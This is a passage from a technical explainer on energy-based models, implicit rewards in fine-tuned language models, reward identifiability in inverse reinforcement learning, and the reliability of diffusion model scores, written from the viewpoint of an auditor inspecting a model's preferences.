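where N is the maximum length. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average log-ratio between the probabilities that the two models give to text written by the first. If every logit is within 0.01 of its exact value and responses have up to 500 tokens, the bound is 10. A divergence that large would mean that a typical response is about 22,000 times as probable under one model as under the other. The real divergence may be much smaller, but the maximum covers every possible context, including strange ones that no training text contains, and a low average training loss does not control it.

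The same paper's experiments used synthetic language models small enough to compute Z exactly. An EBM that read whole sequences and an autoregressive model that read only from left to right reached the same minimum loss, and their loss curves were nearly the same throughout training. Converting the EBM's scores with the equations reproduced the autoregressive model's logits. These results confirm the algebra and show that training can reach both optima at that size.

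*Beyond Autoregression* (2024) cites evidence that next-token predictors do badly at planning tasks, and some researchers blame a short-sighted training objective. Blondel and colleagues reply that a perfect next-token predictor must already take all futures into account, because V is part of every logit. They attribute planning failures to the difficulty of reaching that optimum. They also acknowledge that the network must both score the next token and estimate, from the past alone, the value of everything that could follow, whereas an EBM only has to score the finished text. They leave open which is easier to learn.

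### Fine-tuning and the implicit reward

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained language model to earn a high reward without moving too far from a reference model π_ref, often the model they started with. Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, write this as choosing the model π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r(x, y) is now the reward of a whole response and β sets the strength of the pull towards the reference. This β acts as a temperature, so it corresponds to 1/β in the Boltzmann formula for human choices.

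We can find the best π without calculus. For a given prompt, define

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logs and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Substituting this for r turns the objective into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the unique optimum. It is an EBM with the reference model as its starting point, which Dai and Du call a residual EBM.

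The rearranged equation gives the implicit reward, which an inspector can compute from two sets of probabilities without a reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, relies on the same equation. When people compare two responses to the same prompt, the Boltzmann formula uses only the difference between their rewards, so the unknown β log Z(x) cancels. Developers can then write that difference in terms of the language model's probabilities and train the model directly on the comparisons.

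The four sequences from before show why the ratio matters. In this example, the rewards are unchanged, β = 1 and the reference model strongly favours ab and ba.

| Sequence | Reward | Reference probability | Fine-tuned probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 2 | 0.10 | 0.296 | 1.08 |
| ab | 0 | 0.40 | 0.160 | −0.92 |
| ba | 1 | 0.40 | 0.435 | 0.08 |
| bb | 1 | 0.10 | 0.109 | 0.08 |

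The fine-tuned model writes ba most often, although aa has the highest reward, because ba was already common before fine-tuning. Its probabilities reflect both how common each output was originally and how much reward it earned. The log-ratios separate the two, and adding log Z ≈ 0.92 to each recovers the rewards exactly.

Training strongly encouraged the sequence *aa*, but it made *a* less likely as the first token, from 50% in the reference model to 46% in the fine-tuned model. This happened because the reference model usually follows *a* with *b*, and *ab* gets no reward. Comparing only first tokens is again misleading, because it suggests that training discouraged *a*.

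### When fine-tuned models break the formula

The formula gives the reward used in training only if training reached the optimum. Tan and Hong's theorems about instruction-tuned models assume that it did. In practice, developers stop training early, and training can produce only models that the network can represent. Blondel and colleagues therefore describe this kind of fine-tuning as distilling an energy-based model into an autoregressive one, which leaves errors.

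An inspector could not detect such errors from the formula alone, because any model that gives every response some probability is the exact optimum for its own implicit reward. If somebody added random noise to the weights of the reference model, the formula would return a reward that the noisy model maximises perfectly. As in the bottle-cap problem, the log-ratio correctly describes how the model's behaviour changed, but we need other evidence to call that change a preference or to identify it with the developers' reward. Experiments with known rewards can measure how much the log-ratio differs from the developers' reward.

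The penalty also has to be a KL divergence. Dai and Du show that, within a broad family of penalties, only KL leads to an exponential optimum, and Blondel and colleagues note that several recent papers use other members of the family. With a chi-squared penalty, the ratio π*/π_ref rises linearly with reward. If the reference model gives our four sequences equal probability and β = 2, the ratios are 1.5 for aa, 1 for ba and bb, and 0.5 for ab. Applying the KL formula to these ratios would keep the sequences in the correct order, but it would put the reward for aa 0.81 above ba and the reward for ba 1.39 above ab, when both gaps are actually 1.

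Finally, the inspector needs the right reference model and the right β. If developers fine-tune in two stages with rewards r₁ and r₂, comparing the final model with the original one gives r₁/β₁ + r₂/β₂, even if both stages reached their optimum. To isolate the second stage's effect, the inspector would need the checkpoint from between the two stages, which companies seldom release.

### What networks of limited size can express

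A table with an entry for every context can hold any preferences. In *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) consider models whose number of parameters and computing time grow only polynomially with the length of the text. Under these limits, they find preferences that a small EBM can express but no autoregressive model can.

The construction uses logical formulas such as "(A or B) and (not A or C)". A valid string consists of a formula followed by a setting of its variables that makes it true. For this formula, 101 is valid, because it makes A true, B false and C true. Scoring a complete string is easy, since a short program can substitute the values and check whether the formula is true. But predicting the first digit after the formula requires a model to determine whether any solution starts with 1. With three variables it could try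 all eight settings, but the number of settings doubles with every extra variable. This is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of a problem whose solutions are easy to check and, as far as anyone knows, hard to find.

Under a widely believed assumption from complexity theory, Lin and colleagues prove that no feasible autoregressive model gives positive probability to exactly the valid strings or approximates all the next-token probabilities to within a constant factor. Their most relevant theorem for inspecting preferences is that any feasible autoregressive model that gives every valid string positive probability must rank some invalid string at least as high as a valid one, however much data it is trained on.

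These are worst-case results about long strings. Lin and colleagues argue that they apply to real language tasks such as logical inference, but they don't know whether most easily checked sets of strings cause the same problem. In their pilot experiments, EBMs trained from scratch predicted held-out text worse than comparable autoregressive models. Multiplying a pretrained language model's probabilities by a learned correction worked better, with a small but statistically significant improvement for both architectures and all three datasets. A large language model may be able to express everything that everyday preferences require.

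Lin and colleagues compare four families of models by what each gives up.

| Model family | Manageable number of parameters | Easy to score a given text | Easy to sample and normalise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard autoregressive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Energy-based | Yes | Yes | No |
| Autoregressive with hidden steps | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lookup table | No | Yes | Yes |

The top row gives an inspector of language models an advantage. The inspector can calculate that a standard language model gives a dangerous instruction a probability of one in a billion after a given prompt. With most EBMs, the inspector can only determine that the instruction is less probable than some other response. In both cases, the inspector still has to find out which responses to check. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) points out that finding a language model's most probable complete text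 can be hard even when every next-token probability is easy to compute.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, belong in the third row. The steps let them avoid the limits that Lin and colleagues prove, but the probability of an answer is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it. An inspector can estimate this probability by running the model 1,000 times and counting how often the answer appears. This works for common answers but will almost certainly miss one with a probability of one in a million.

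When a model reasons before answering, an answer's implicit reward can be easier to compute than its probability. If developers reward only the final answer and training reaches the KL optimum, the log-ratio for a chain of reasoning together with its answer is the same for every chain that ends in that answer. One chain per answer is then enough to compare two answers. If several chains that end in the same answer have different log-ratios, either training fell short of the optimum or the reward also depended on the reasoning.

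### Why the form can matter when the function is the same

Two descriptions of the same preferences can differ greatly in how easy they are to read. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) gives an example from linguistics, where Optimality Theory in the 1990s replaced complicated step-by-step procedures for generating linguistic forms with direct descriptions of what those procedures seemed designed to achieve. The paper likens the procedures to autoregressive models and the direct descriptions to EBMs.

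Dai and Du describe how developers can also combine requirements by summing their energies, without training a new model, provided that the terms have suitable relative scales and they can sample from the result. In the original two-token example, suppose a designer adds a reward of 1 for ending in *b*. The sequence rewards become 2, 1, 1 and 2, and anyone who reads the list of terms can see the new rule. In the equivalent next-token model, the rule changes the first-token logits even though it concerns only the last token. Both become 2.31, so the probability of starting with *a* falls from 61% to 50%.

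This advantage disappears if developers train one deep network to reproduce the combined score. The rule about b then has no term of its own, just like the Sudoku rule about the centre cell, whether the network outputs energies or logits.

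## Theory: what a known energy function still does not tell you

Even an energy that gives every rule its own term can be hard to read, because the rules may conflict. Three units are enough to show this. Physicists call them spins and let each be +1 or −1:

E = s₁s₂ + s₂s₃ + s₁s₃

For example, three nurses might each work mornings (+1) or evenings (−1), and each pair wants different shifts. A pair on the same shift adds 1 to the energy, and a pair on different shifts subtracts 1. With only two shifts, at least two nurses must share one, so no rota satisfies every pair. If all three nurses share a shift, the energy is 3. In each of the other six rotas, two nurses share a shift and the third works alone, so the energy is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

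Six of the eight rotas therefore tie for the lowest energy, and the formula doesn't determine who works with whom. Z is 6e + 2e⁻³ ≈ 16.4, so each of the six has a probability of about 16.6%. Each pair shares a shift about 34% of the time, even though its coupling gives different shifts a lower energy.

Reading a single coupling can even lead to the wrong prediction. Suppose nurses 1 and 2 mind sharing a shift much less than the other pairs do, so their coupling falls from 1 to 0.2. The coupling still favours different shifts, but they now work together about 72% of the time, because both avoid nurse 3 more strongly than they avoid each other.

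The weights also depend on how we code the units. With 0 for evenings and 1 for mornings, as in the rain and umbrella example, the original energy becomes

E = 4(x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃) − 4(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) + 3

Each nurse now seems strongly biased towards mornings, yet still works mornings exactly half the time. The energies of whole rotas are the same in both versions, so they are safer to interpret than individual weights.

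### Finding what the model likes best

Listing all the states works for three spins but not for 300, so an inspector needs a faster method to find a large model's lowest-energy state. *On the computational complexity of Ising spin glass models* (Barahona, 1982) showed when such a method is likely to exist. An Ising model consists of ±1 spins with pairwise couplings and sometimes a magnetic field, which acts like a bias on each spin. A Boltzmann machine without hidden units is the same model with its states coded differently.

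Barahona studied two problems, finding a lowest-energy state and computing Z. On a finite two-dimensional grid without a field, the steps needed for either grow polynomially with the size of the grid. Both problems are NP-hard on a two-dimensional grid with a field and on a three-dimensional grid. Nobody has found an efficient algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and such an algorithm would also solve satisfiability, the problem from the previous section, efficiently. A Boltzmann machine can have biases and couple any unit to any other, so the general problem includes Barahona's hard cases.

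This theorem is about the worst case. A particular trained machine's energy may still be easy to minimise, and the fast Sudoku solvers described earlier show that some are. An auditor who finds a low-energy state with harmful content has a definite result. But if the auditor finds only harmless states, a harmful one with even lower energy may still exist, and the theorem means that no efficient general method can rule that out.

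### Estimating how probable something is

Restricted Boltzmann machines (RBMs) have hard cases too, despite their simpler structure. In *Restricted Boltzmann Machines are Hard to Approximately Evaluate or Simulate*, Long and Servedio (2010) considered RBMs with n visible and n hidden units and weights as large as ψ(n), where ψ can be any function that grows faster than n.

If P ≠ NP, the standard assumption that NP-hard problems have no efficient algorithms, then for some constant ε > 0 no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate Z for all of these machines to within a factor of e^(εψ(n)). The same limit applies to estimating the probability of a given configuration. So no such algorithm can achieve even a factor of e^(Kn), however large the constant K. For K = 1 and n = 100, that factor is about 10⁴³, although the theorem concerns growth with n and doesn't apply to any one machine of that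 size.

They also show that, under a similar assumption for algorithms that use randomness (RP ≠ NP), no polynomial-time algorithm can construct, for every such RBM, an efficient sampler that matches the RBM's probability for every event to within 1/12.

The proof connects Z to the lowest energy. Leave out the biases and let M be minus the lowest energy. Z is then a sum of 4ⁿ terms, the largest of which is e^M, so

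e^M ≤ Z ≤ 4ⁿ · e^M

When the weights grow faster than n, M can become so large that the factor 4ⁿ hardly matters. Even a crude estimate of Z would then give an approximate value of M. Alon and Naor had already shown that approximating M is NP-hard.

Even in the hardest of these machines, an inspector can still compare two visible configurations because, as Long and Servedio note, their unnormalised scores are easy to compute.

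Z is often easier to compute or estimate for RBMs used in practice. Dabelow and Ueda (2022), in *Three Learning Stages and Accuracy-Efficiency Tradeoff of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, point out that the time needed to compute Z exactly grows exponentially only with the size of the smaller layer. An RBM with 784 pixels and 20 hidden units needs about a million terms, which a laptop can add up. For larger machines, *On the Quantitative Analysis of Deep Belief Networks* shows how to estimate Z efficiently with annealed importance sampling, which moves in small steps from a simple distribution with a known Z to the trained one. The estimate is not guaranteed to be accurate for every RBM. Long and Servedio suggest that RBMs may work well in practice because their weights are smaller than those in the proofs.

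### Constants and contexts

Some questions have no answer even with unlimited computing power, because several energy functions describe the same model. Adding a constant to every energy leaves the probabilities unchanged, so energies can be compared within one model but not reliably between models. Suppose safety training raises the energy of a dangerous answer from 3 to 4 and the energy of every other answer by 2. Relative to each other answer, the dangerous one is now 2.7 times as probable as before, even though its energy rose. For the same reason, the threshold in a rule such as "block everything with an energy above 5" has to be reset for each new version of the model.

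As Dai and Du note, a model that scores responses to a context x leaves the energy less constrained, because each context has its own Z(x). We can add any function c(x) to the energy without changing the probabilities, since Z(x) cancels it. In the following example, a model can only help or refuse.

| Request | Energy of helping | Energy of refusing | Probability of helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bake a cake | 2 | 4 | 88% |
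| Pick a lock | 9 | 12 | 95% |

The model is more likely to help with the lock than with the cake, but an auditor who compared only the two energies of helping would conclude that it is much more likely to help with the cake. Energies from different contexts become comparable if the auditor subtracts the energy of the same reference response, such as a refusal, in each context. The differences here are 2 for the cake and 3 for the lock, which are the log-odds of helping rather than refusing. A language model's implicit reward contains the same kind of offset, the unknown β log Z(x), and so does the energy in an energy-based robot policy, where the context is what the robot observes.

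A joint energy over requests and responses doesn't have this freedom, because a single Z covers all pairs. But it measures how probable the request and response are together. If people ask about cakes a thousand times as often as about locks, that alone gives helping with cakes a lower energy.

### Rewards inferred from behaviour

Inferring a reward from an agent's actions leaves still more open. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, examined which changes to a reward leave the best behaviour unchanged. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is one. Another, called potential-based shaping, gives every state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

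γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, says how much a reward loses value with each step of delay. Over a whole path, the added terms cancel except at the two ends. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any other change can make a different behaviour optimal, unless we know more about the environment.

A delivery robot needs a master key to open a storeroom, and its discount factor γ is 0.9. Reward A gives it 10 for opening the storeroom and 0 otherwise, so taking the key and then opening the door is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Reward B adds potential-based shaping to reward A, with a potential of 5 for the state of holding the key and 0 for all other states. Taking the key now earns 4.5, opening the door earns 5 and giving the key back earns −5. Under reward B, the same plan is worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9.

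Rewards A and B predict the same actions, but the robot seems to value having a master key for its own sake only under B. An auditor might reasonably worry about a robot with that value. The division of reward among tokens in the previous section was ambiguous in the same way, because moving 5 units from the first token to the second is potential-based shaping with γ = 1.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much one environment leaves open. They assume an agent whose randomness follows the soft Bellman equation from the previous section, now with discounting and a temperature λ. For any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and any choice of values v for the states, exactly one reward produces that policy and those values:

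f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ · (average of v over the states that a can lead to)

Even perfect knowledge of the policy gives no information about v. With 100 states and 4 actions, the reward has 400 entries. The probabilities in each state add up to one, so the policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, which leaves 100 undetermined, one per state.

A second environment can remove nearly all of this freedom. Suppose somebody takes the key off its hook. If reward B gives 4.5 for reaching for the hook, the robot will keep reaching, whereas under reward A it has no reason to. Cao and colleagues prove that observing behavior under the same reward in two environments, or under two discount rates, determines that reward up to a constant, provided the two cases differ enough in how actions affect future value. If the two cases are nearly alike in this respect, small errors in the estimated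 policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

The second building distinguishes reward A from reward B only because B rewards reaching the hook. If B instead rewards obtaining the key, as in the formula of Ng and colleagues, reaching an empty hook gives no reward under either A or B. A and B then lead to the same behaviour in every building, as long as the discount rate stays the same. The auditor still can't tell whether the key is a means or an end, but this no longer affects any forecast of the robot's behaviour.

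A more dangerous ambiguity arises when rewards depend on partly random outcomes. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) use the term S′-redistribution for any change to the rewards that keeps each action's average reward the same. Suppose a robot that crosses a wet floor falls 10% of the time. The average reward for crossing is 0.4 whether the robot gets 1 for crossing safely and −5 for falling, or 0 for crossing safely and +4 for falling. Its behaviour on this floor therefore cannot show whether it is rewarded or penalised for falling. On a wetter floor, where it falls half the time, the averages are −2 and +2, and robots with these two rewards would act quite differently.

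Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Whatever average reward is chosen for each action in a new environment, some reward function fits the old behaviour perfectly and also produces the chosen averages wherever the effects of the actions have changed. The result holds only if rewards can depend on the outcome of an action, not just on the state and the action.

They also show that the kind of data matters a lot. The following table covers the case where data is unlimited, the environment is known, and people or agents behave exactly as modeled.

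| Data | What remains open about the reward |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Boltzmann probabilities of all actions in every state | Potential-based shaping and S′-redistribution |
| Boltzmann comparisons of whole trajectories from the start | Shaping with equal potentials at all starting states, and rewards for unreachable transitions |
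| Boltzmann comparisons of fragments of any length | Only rewards for impossible transitions |

Noise is useful in the last two rows because error rates reveal the size of a preference as well as its direction. Somebody who chooses the better of two options 60% of the time probably sees a smaller difference between them than somebody who chooses it 99% of the time. This works only if the errors follow the Boltzmann formula. The third row also roughly describes the position of an inspector who can evaluate an energy over whole trajectories and who accepts the Boltzmann assumption. After dividing out the environment's probabilities, the inspector can use the energy to find differences in total reward, but not how the total divides among steps.

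More data from one environment doesn't determine which of the many rewards that fit the data is the true one. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves how fast an estimate converges as data accumulate, but it converges to a representative reward that a least-squares rule picks from those that fit.

### Energies that don't describe the model's output

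A learned energy function can also fail to describe what the system produces. Maximum-likelihood training requires samples from the model, which developers of image EBMs usually generate with Langevin dynamics. This method changes an image in many small steps, each combining a move toward lower energy with some random noise. In theory, the process should run until the distribution of images settles, but developers often stopped it after about 100 steps.

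In *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*, Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues (2019) kept the sampler running on their own networks and on networks that others had trained. Realistic images turned into oversaturated ones with much lower energy than any real photograph. The researchers report this defect in every earlier energy function of this type, regardless of the network's structure or the sampler's starting point.

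The cause was the short sampling run. The network had learned to make its energy just steep enough for 100 steps to lead from random noise to a realistic image, and training never tested where longer runs would lead. In two-dimensional tests where the true distribution was known, the short-run samples matched it, but the learned energy was far too sharply concentrated. Nijkamp, Zhu and colleagues describe the result as "a wrong sampler of a wrong model" in *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model* (2019). They keep the sampler, which produces good images, and discard the energy.

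An inspector who read such an energy function would conclude that the system is more likely to generate garish images than photographs, but it generates photographs. The images it tends to generate depend on the starting noise and the number of steps as well as the energy.

Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues, who diagnosed the problem, also found the first fix. They obtained realistic long-run samples by tuning the noise and running 500 steps per update, starting each run from the images of an earlier one. Starting from fresh noise each time required about 20,000 steps. Valid energies were therefore possible but took a lot of computation, and *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (OuYang, Grenioux and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) still describes direct maximum likelihood as computationally prohibitive.

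OuYang and colleagues' own method avoids sampling from the model during training. It learns energies for data at several noise levels by combining two losses. The first is the usual score-matching loss of diffusion models, which alone is nearly insensitive to how much probability belongs to each of several separate clusters. The second trains the model to classify which noise level a sample came from, using only the model's energies. This classification loss depends on the height of each density as well as its slope, so errors in the relative weight of clusters affect it. Classification alone isn't enough either, because multiplying the densities at all noise levels by the same function of the input leaves the classifications unchanged. The researchers prove that the true distribution is the combined loss's only optimum, and they check learned energies against the exact energies of Gaussian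 mixtures.

A trained network may still miss that optimum, so inspectors should test the energy function they are given. One simple check is to run the sampler ten times longer than the developers did and see whether the samples still look like the system's normal outputs.

### Low energy for unfamiliar data

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that several kinds of image model gave low energies to unfamiliar inputs. We might expect high energies, since a well-trained energy measures how typical an input is. They trained Glow, a model that computes exact densities, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. It gave low energies to images from SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers.

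A model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs assigned a higher density to images of house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 photographs. The house numbers averaged 2.39 bits per dimension and the photographs 3.46, and fewer bits mean a higher density. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the average gap is about 3,300 bits per image. A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise assigned a higher density to handwritten digits than to clothing. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign a higher density to CIFAR-10 photographs.

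Nalisnick and colleagues observed the same failure in variational autoencoders and in PixelCNN, which generates images pixel by pixel, much as a language model generates text. Their result gives reason for caution in reading any log-density as a measure of familiarity. They didn't test energy-based models, so it doesn't favor one family over another.

Part of the explanation may be geometry. If 1,000 independent variables each follow a standard normal distribution, the energy is half the sum of their squares, which averages 500 and rarely strays more than about 50 from that. The energy reaches its minimum of 0 when every variable is zero, but samples almost never come close to that point. Even with the exact energy function, an auditor who searched for its minimum would learn almost nothing about typical samples.

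Researchers still disagree about how much this explains. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes two rival accounts: that the learned density contains errors, or that it is dominated by local image features that many datasets share. Better models haven't solved the problem. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reproduced the failure and found that partly trained models mostly detected unfamiliar images better than fully trained ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) found that a density model's detection improved steadily as the model got steadily worse, and that a diffusion transformer could fail catastrophically at the task.

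Existing repairs change how people use the density. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists several, including likelihood ratios, corrections for image complexity and typicality tests. A typicality test would flag the all-zero input above because its energy is 500 below the usual value. A likelihood ratio compares the model with a second one that captures general background features, much as the implicit reward compares a fine-tuned language model with its reference. Besides the input's energy, a typicality test needs the usual range of energies, and a likelihood ratio needs a second model.

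## Theory and simulation: what a diffusion model's score says about preferences

A diffusion model returns only the score, which is the slope of log-probability, and not an energy that an inspector could put through these tests. Adding up the slopes along a path between two images shows which one is more probable under the model, but only if the slopes all come from a single energy function and the network has learned them accurately along the whole path, including parts that contain no data. These conditions can also fail when extracting a reward from a robot's diffusion policy and in some ways of combining scores.

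### Slopes that run in a circle

A hiker who walks a loop on a mountain climbs as much as they descend. Likewise, the slopes given by a conservative field cancel around any closed loop, but the slopes given by an ordinary diffusion network may not.

A simplified version of an example from Horvat and Pfister (2024), in *On gauge freedom, conservativity and intrinsic dimensionality estimation in diffusion models*, shows what can go wrong. Suppose the data follow a standard normal distribution in two dimensions. The true score at a point (x, y) is (−x, −y), which points straight at the centre. A network has learned this score plus a swirl:

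s(x, y) = (−x − 0.5y, −y + 0.5x)

Four points at distance 1 from the centre, to the east, north, west and south, are equally probable. But if an inspector moves anticlockwise around the circle and adds up the network's slopes, each quarter turn adds 0.79 to the apparent log-probability, so each point seems 2.2 times as probable as the one before it. After a full circle, east seems 23 times as probable as itself. The apparent change in log-probability from east to north also depends on the route. It is +0.79 along the quarter circle, +0.50 along a straight line and −2.36 the long way round the circle.

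The swirl doesn't change the distribution of the samples. It moves points along circles around the centre, and the true density is constant on each circle, so points don't pile up anywhere. Horvat and Pfister prove more generally that any learned field splits into the gradient of some function and a remainder that leaves the density unchanged, and that sampling is exact if and only if the gradient part equals the true score. A model can therefore produce perfect samples even when comparing outputs using its learned field gives a circular ranking.

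An inspector can avoid circular comparisons by taking a different route, from each image to pure noise. Diffusion models have a deterministic sampler that turns noise into an image, and running it backwards turns an image into noise. The inspector calculates the density of that noise with a simple formula, then corrects for how much the process stretched or squeezed the space around the image. This gives each image exactly one log-probability, so the comparisons can't be circular. Horvat and Pfister show that these log-probabilities are exact under the same condition as the samples. The calculation takes many passes through the network for every image.

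Some other read-outs do need a conservative field. Horvat and Pfister trained two small diffusion models, one conservative and one unconstrained, on points that lie in a plane within a five-dimensional space. They then tried to work out from each model how many directions the data vary in. The conservative model gave the right answer, two. The results from the unconstrained model didn't separate the two real directions from the other three. In further tests on spheres and other shapes, neither a larger network nor a penalty on non-conservative output fixed this.

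### How far trained networks depart from a single energy

The true score is always a gradient, so *Score Shocks* (2026) points out that any part of a trained network's output that isn't a gradient must come from approximation, discretisation or modelling error. In *Are We Really Learning the Score Function?*, Vuong, McCann and colleagues (2025) trained a small diffusion model on handwritten digits, moved along closed loops through the space of noisy images and added up the network's outputs. A true score would give a total of zero, but the totals were nonzero for all three ways of drawing the loops, and for a second model that worked on compressed images. They saw similar behaviour on CIFAR-10 photographs. The models still generated good images, and Vuong and colleagues conclude that such networks learn a useful flow from noise to data rather than a score in the strict sense.

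Another test for whether a field is conservative needs no loops. In a conservative field, the effect of moving in direction j on the slope in direction i equals the effect of moving in direction i on the slope in direction j. In the swirl example, the two effects are −0.5 and +0.5. For a CIFAR-10 image, the full table of effects has 9.4 million entries, but *Composition and Control with Distilled Energy Diffusion Models and Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) shows how to estimate its asymmetry with little compute, using products with random vectors.

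Physicists have run similar checks on diffusion models of lattice fields and found that the learned score is close to conservative. *Diffusion Models for Sampling Near Criticality in Lattice Field Theories* (2026) reports a departure orders of magnitude below the value for a random field, but orders of magnitude above the value for a truly conservative one. It adds that a conservative score can still be wrong, so passing this test doesn't make a read-out correct. *Combining complex Langevin dynamics with score-based and energy-based diffusion models* (2025) notes that integrating a score that isn't conservative doesn't give an unambiguous energy. An inspector could at least integrate along several routes and treat the spread as an error bar. If two images differ by 50 in energy and the routes disagree by 1, the non-conservative part of the score hardly affects the comparison.

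Researchers have disagreed about whether constraining a diffusion model's score network to be the gradient of an energy affects image quality. Salimans and Ho (2021), in *Should EBMs Model the Energy or the Score?*, found that networks constrained this way can do just as well as unconstrained ones of comparable structure. Horvat and Pfister cite later work by Chao and colleagues in which unconstrained networks sometimes produced worse samples but estimated densities better.

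Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Diffusion Models Observe Only Gradients*, offer an explanation. They split the error of a trained score into a gradient part and a remainder, and bound the error in the generated distribution using only the gradient part. They also test this on small pictures of clothing, measuring image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID) between generated and real images, which is lower for better images. The gradient part's rank correlation with FID was 0.96 to 0.97 across networks of three sizes. The total error's rank correlation with FID was 0.76 for the smallest network and 0.94 for the largest.

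During training on images, the gradient part of the error fell by a factor of between 100 and 1,000, leaving the remainder as most of the error. This is a problem for anyone who wants to integrate the score, because the remainder makes the result depend on the path taken. Developers who judge a model by its images have no reason to notice this error.

### Slopes that miss the size of a cluster

Even a perfectly conservative score can fail to show how a model ranks two very different options. Suppose drivers on a delivery route always take either the motorway or the coast road. Their recorded trips form two separate clusters, and if both roads were available, the share of trips in each cluster shows which road the drivers prefer. At low noise, the score describes the shape of each cluster well but barely depends on the share of trips in it.

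Zhang, Barber and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Healing the Blindness of Score Matching*, illustrate this with an example that they credit to a 2020 paper by Wenliang and Kanagawa. Two clusters on a line are centred at −5 and +5, and each follows a normal distribution with variance 1. In one dataset the left cluster holds 20% of the points and the right one 80%. In the other dataset the shares are reversed. The score in both cases is

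s(x) = −x + 5 · (R(x) − L(x))

where R(x) and L(x) are the probabilities that a point found at x came from the right or the left cluster. The shares affect the score only through R and L. At x = 5, R is almost exactly 1 whatever the shares are, because a point from the left cluster would have to lie ten standard deviations from its centre. The two scores there differ by less than 10⁻²⁰. At x = 0, a point is equally far from both centres, so R and L equal the shares, and the scores are +3 and −3.

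The scores differ by more than 0.002 only within about 1 unit of zero, a strip that contains about 32 of every million data points. Integrating the score from −5 to +5 shows which cluster is larger. The result is +1.39 for one dataset and −1.39 for the other (the logarithms of 4 and ¼), and nearly all of the difference comes from the strip. An inspector who integrates a learned score from one cluster to the other therefore relies on the network's output in the region where it had the least training data.

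If the gap between clusters contains no data, more data from the clusters can't help determine their relative shares. Wenliang, Sutherland and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Exponential Family Densities*, note that every reweighting of two fully separated clusters fits equally well under score matching, which trains a model by comparing slopes. Zhang and colleagues used score matching to train a deep energy-based model on four well-separated clusters with shares from 10% to 40%. The model's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution was 3.52. When they mixed the data with a broad normal distribution that bridged the gaps, then subtracted that distribution after training, the divergence fell to 0.17.

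### How noise makes the shares visible

Diffusion models bridge the gaps with noise. If we add noise of variance 24 to every point in the example, each cluster's variance rises from 1 to 25, so its standard deviation rises from 1 to 5. The centres and the shares stay the same. Each centre is now one standard deviation from zero instead of five, and the clusters merge. About 10% of the points lie within 1 unit of zero, up from 0.003%. The score becomes

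s(x) = −x/25 + 0.2 · (R(x) − L(x))

and R(5) is now 0.97 if the right cluster holds 80% of the points but 0.65 if it holds 20%.

| Point | No noise, shares 20/80 | No noise, shares 80/20 | With noise, shares 20/80 | With noise, shares 80/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 3.00 | −3.00 | 0.12 | −0.12 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.02 | −0.14 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.14 |

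The differences in the last two columns look small only because noise flattens all slopes. Diffusion networks usually predict the noise in units of its standard deviation, and at x = 5 the correct predictions for the two datasets differ by 0.62 standard deviations. A network that confused the two datasets would make a large error on ordinary training points.

The amount of noise has to suit the gap between the centres. With centres at −50 and +50, noise of variance 24 would leave each centre ten standard deviations from zero, and the score would again fail to reflect the groups' shares. Diffusion models train on a whole range of noise levels, so at least one is likely to suit the gap. *Connecting Score Matching, Maximum Likelihood, and Expectation-Maximization in Mixed Linear Regression* (Luo and Hashemi, 2026) proves that, for a simple regression model with two groups, score matching over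 the full range eventually estimates the groups' shares as precisely as maximum likelihood does.

In *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity*, Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026) quantify this mechanism with a sensitivity index, the smallest possible ratio of the training loss, averaged over noise levels, to the squared error in a cluster's share. If the index is high, a model can't get the share badly wrong without a noticeable loss. For two normal clusters nine standard deviations apart, the squared error in the share was at most about four times the loss, so a loss of 0.0004 would limit the error to about 4 percentage points. They also prove that the index has a positive lower bound for two round normal clusters in any number of dimensions.

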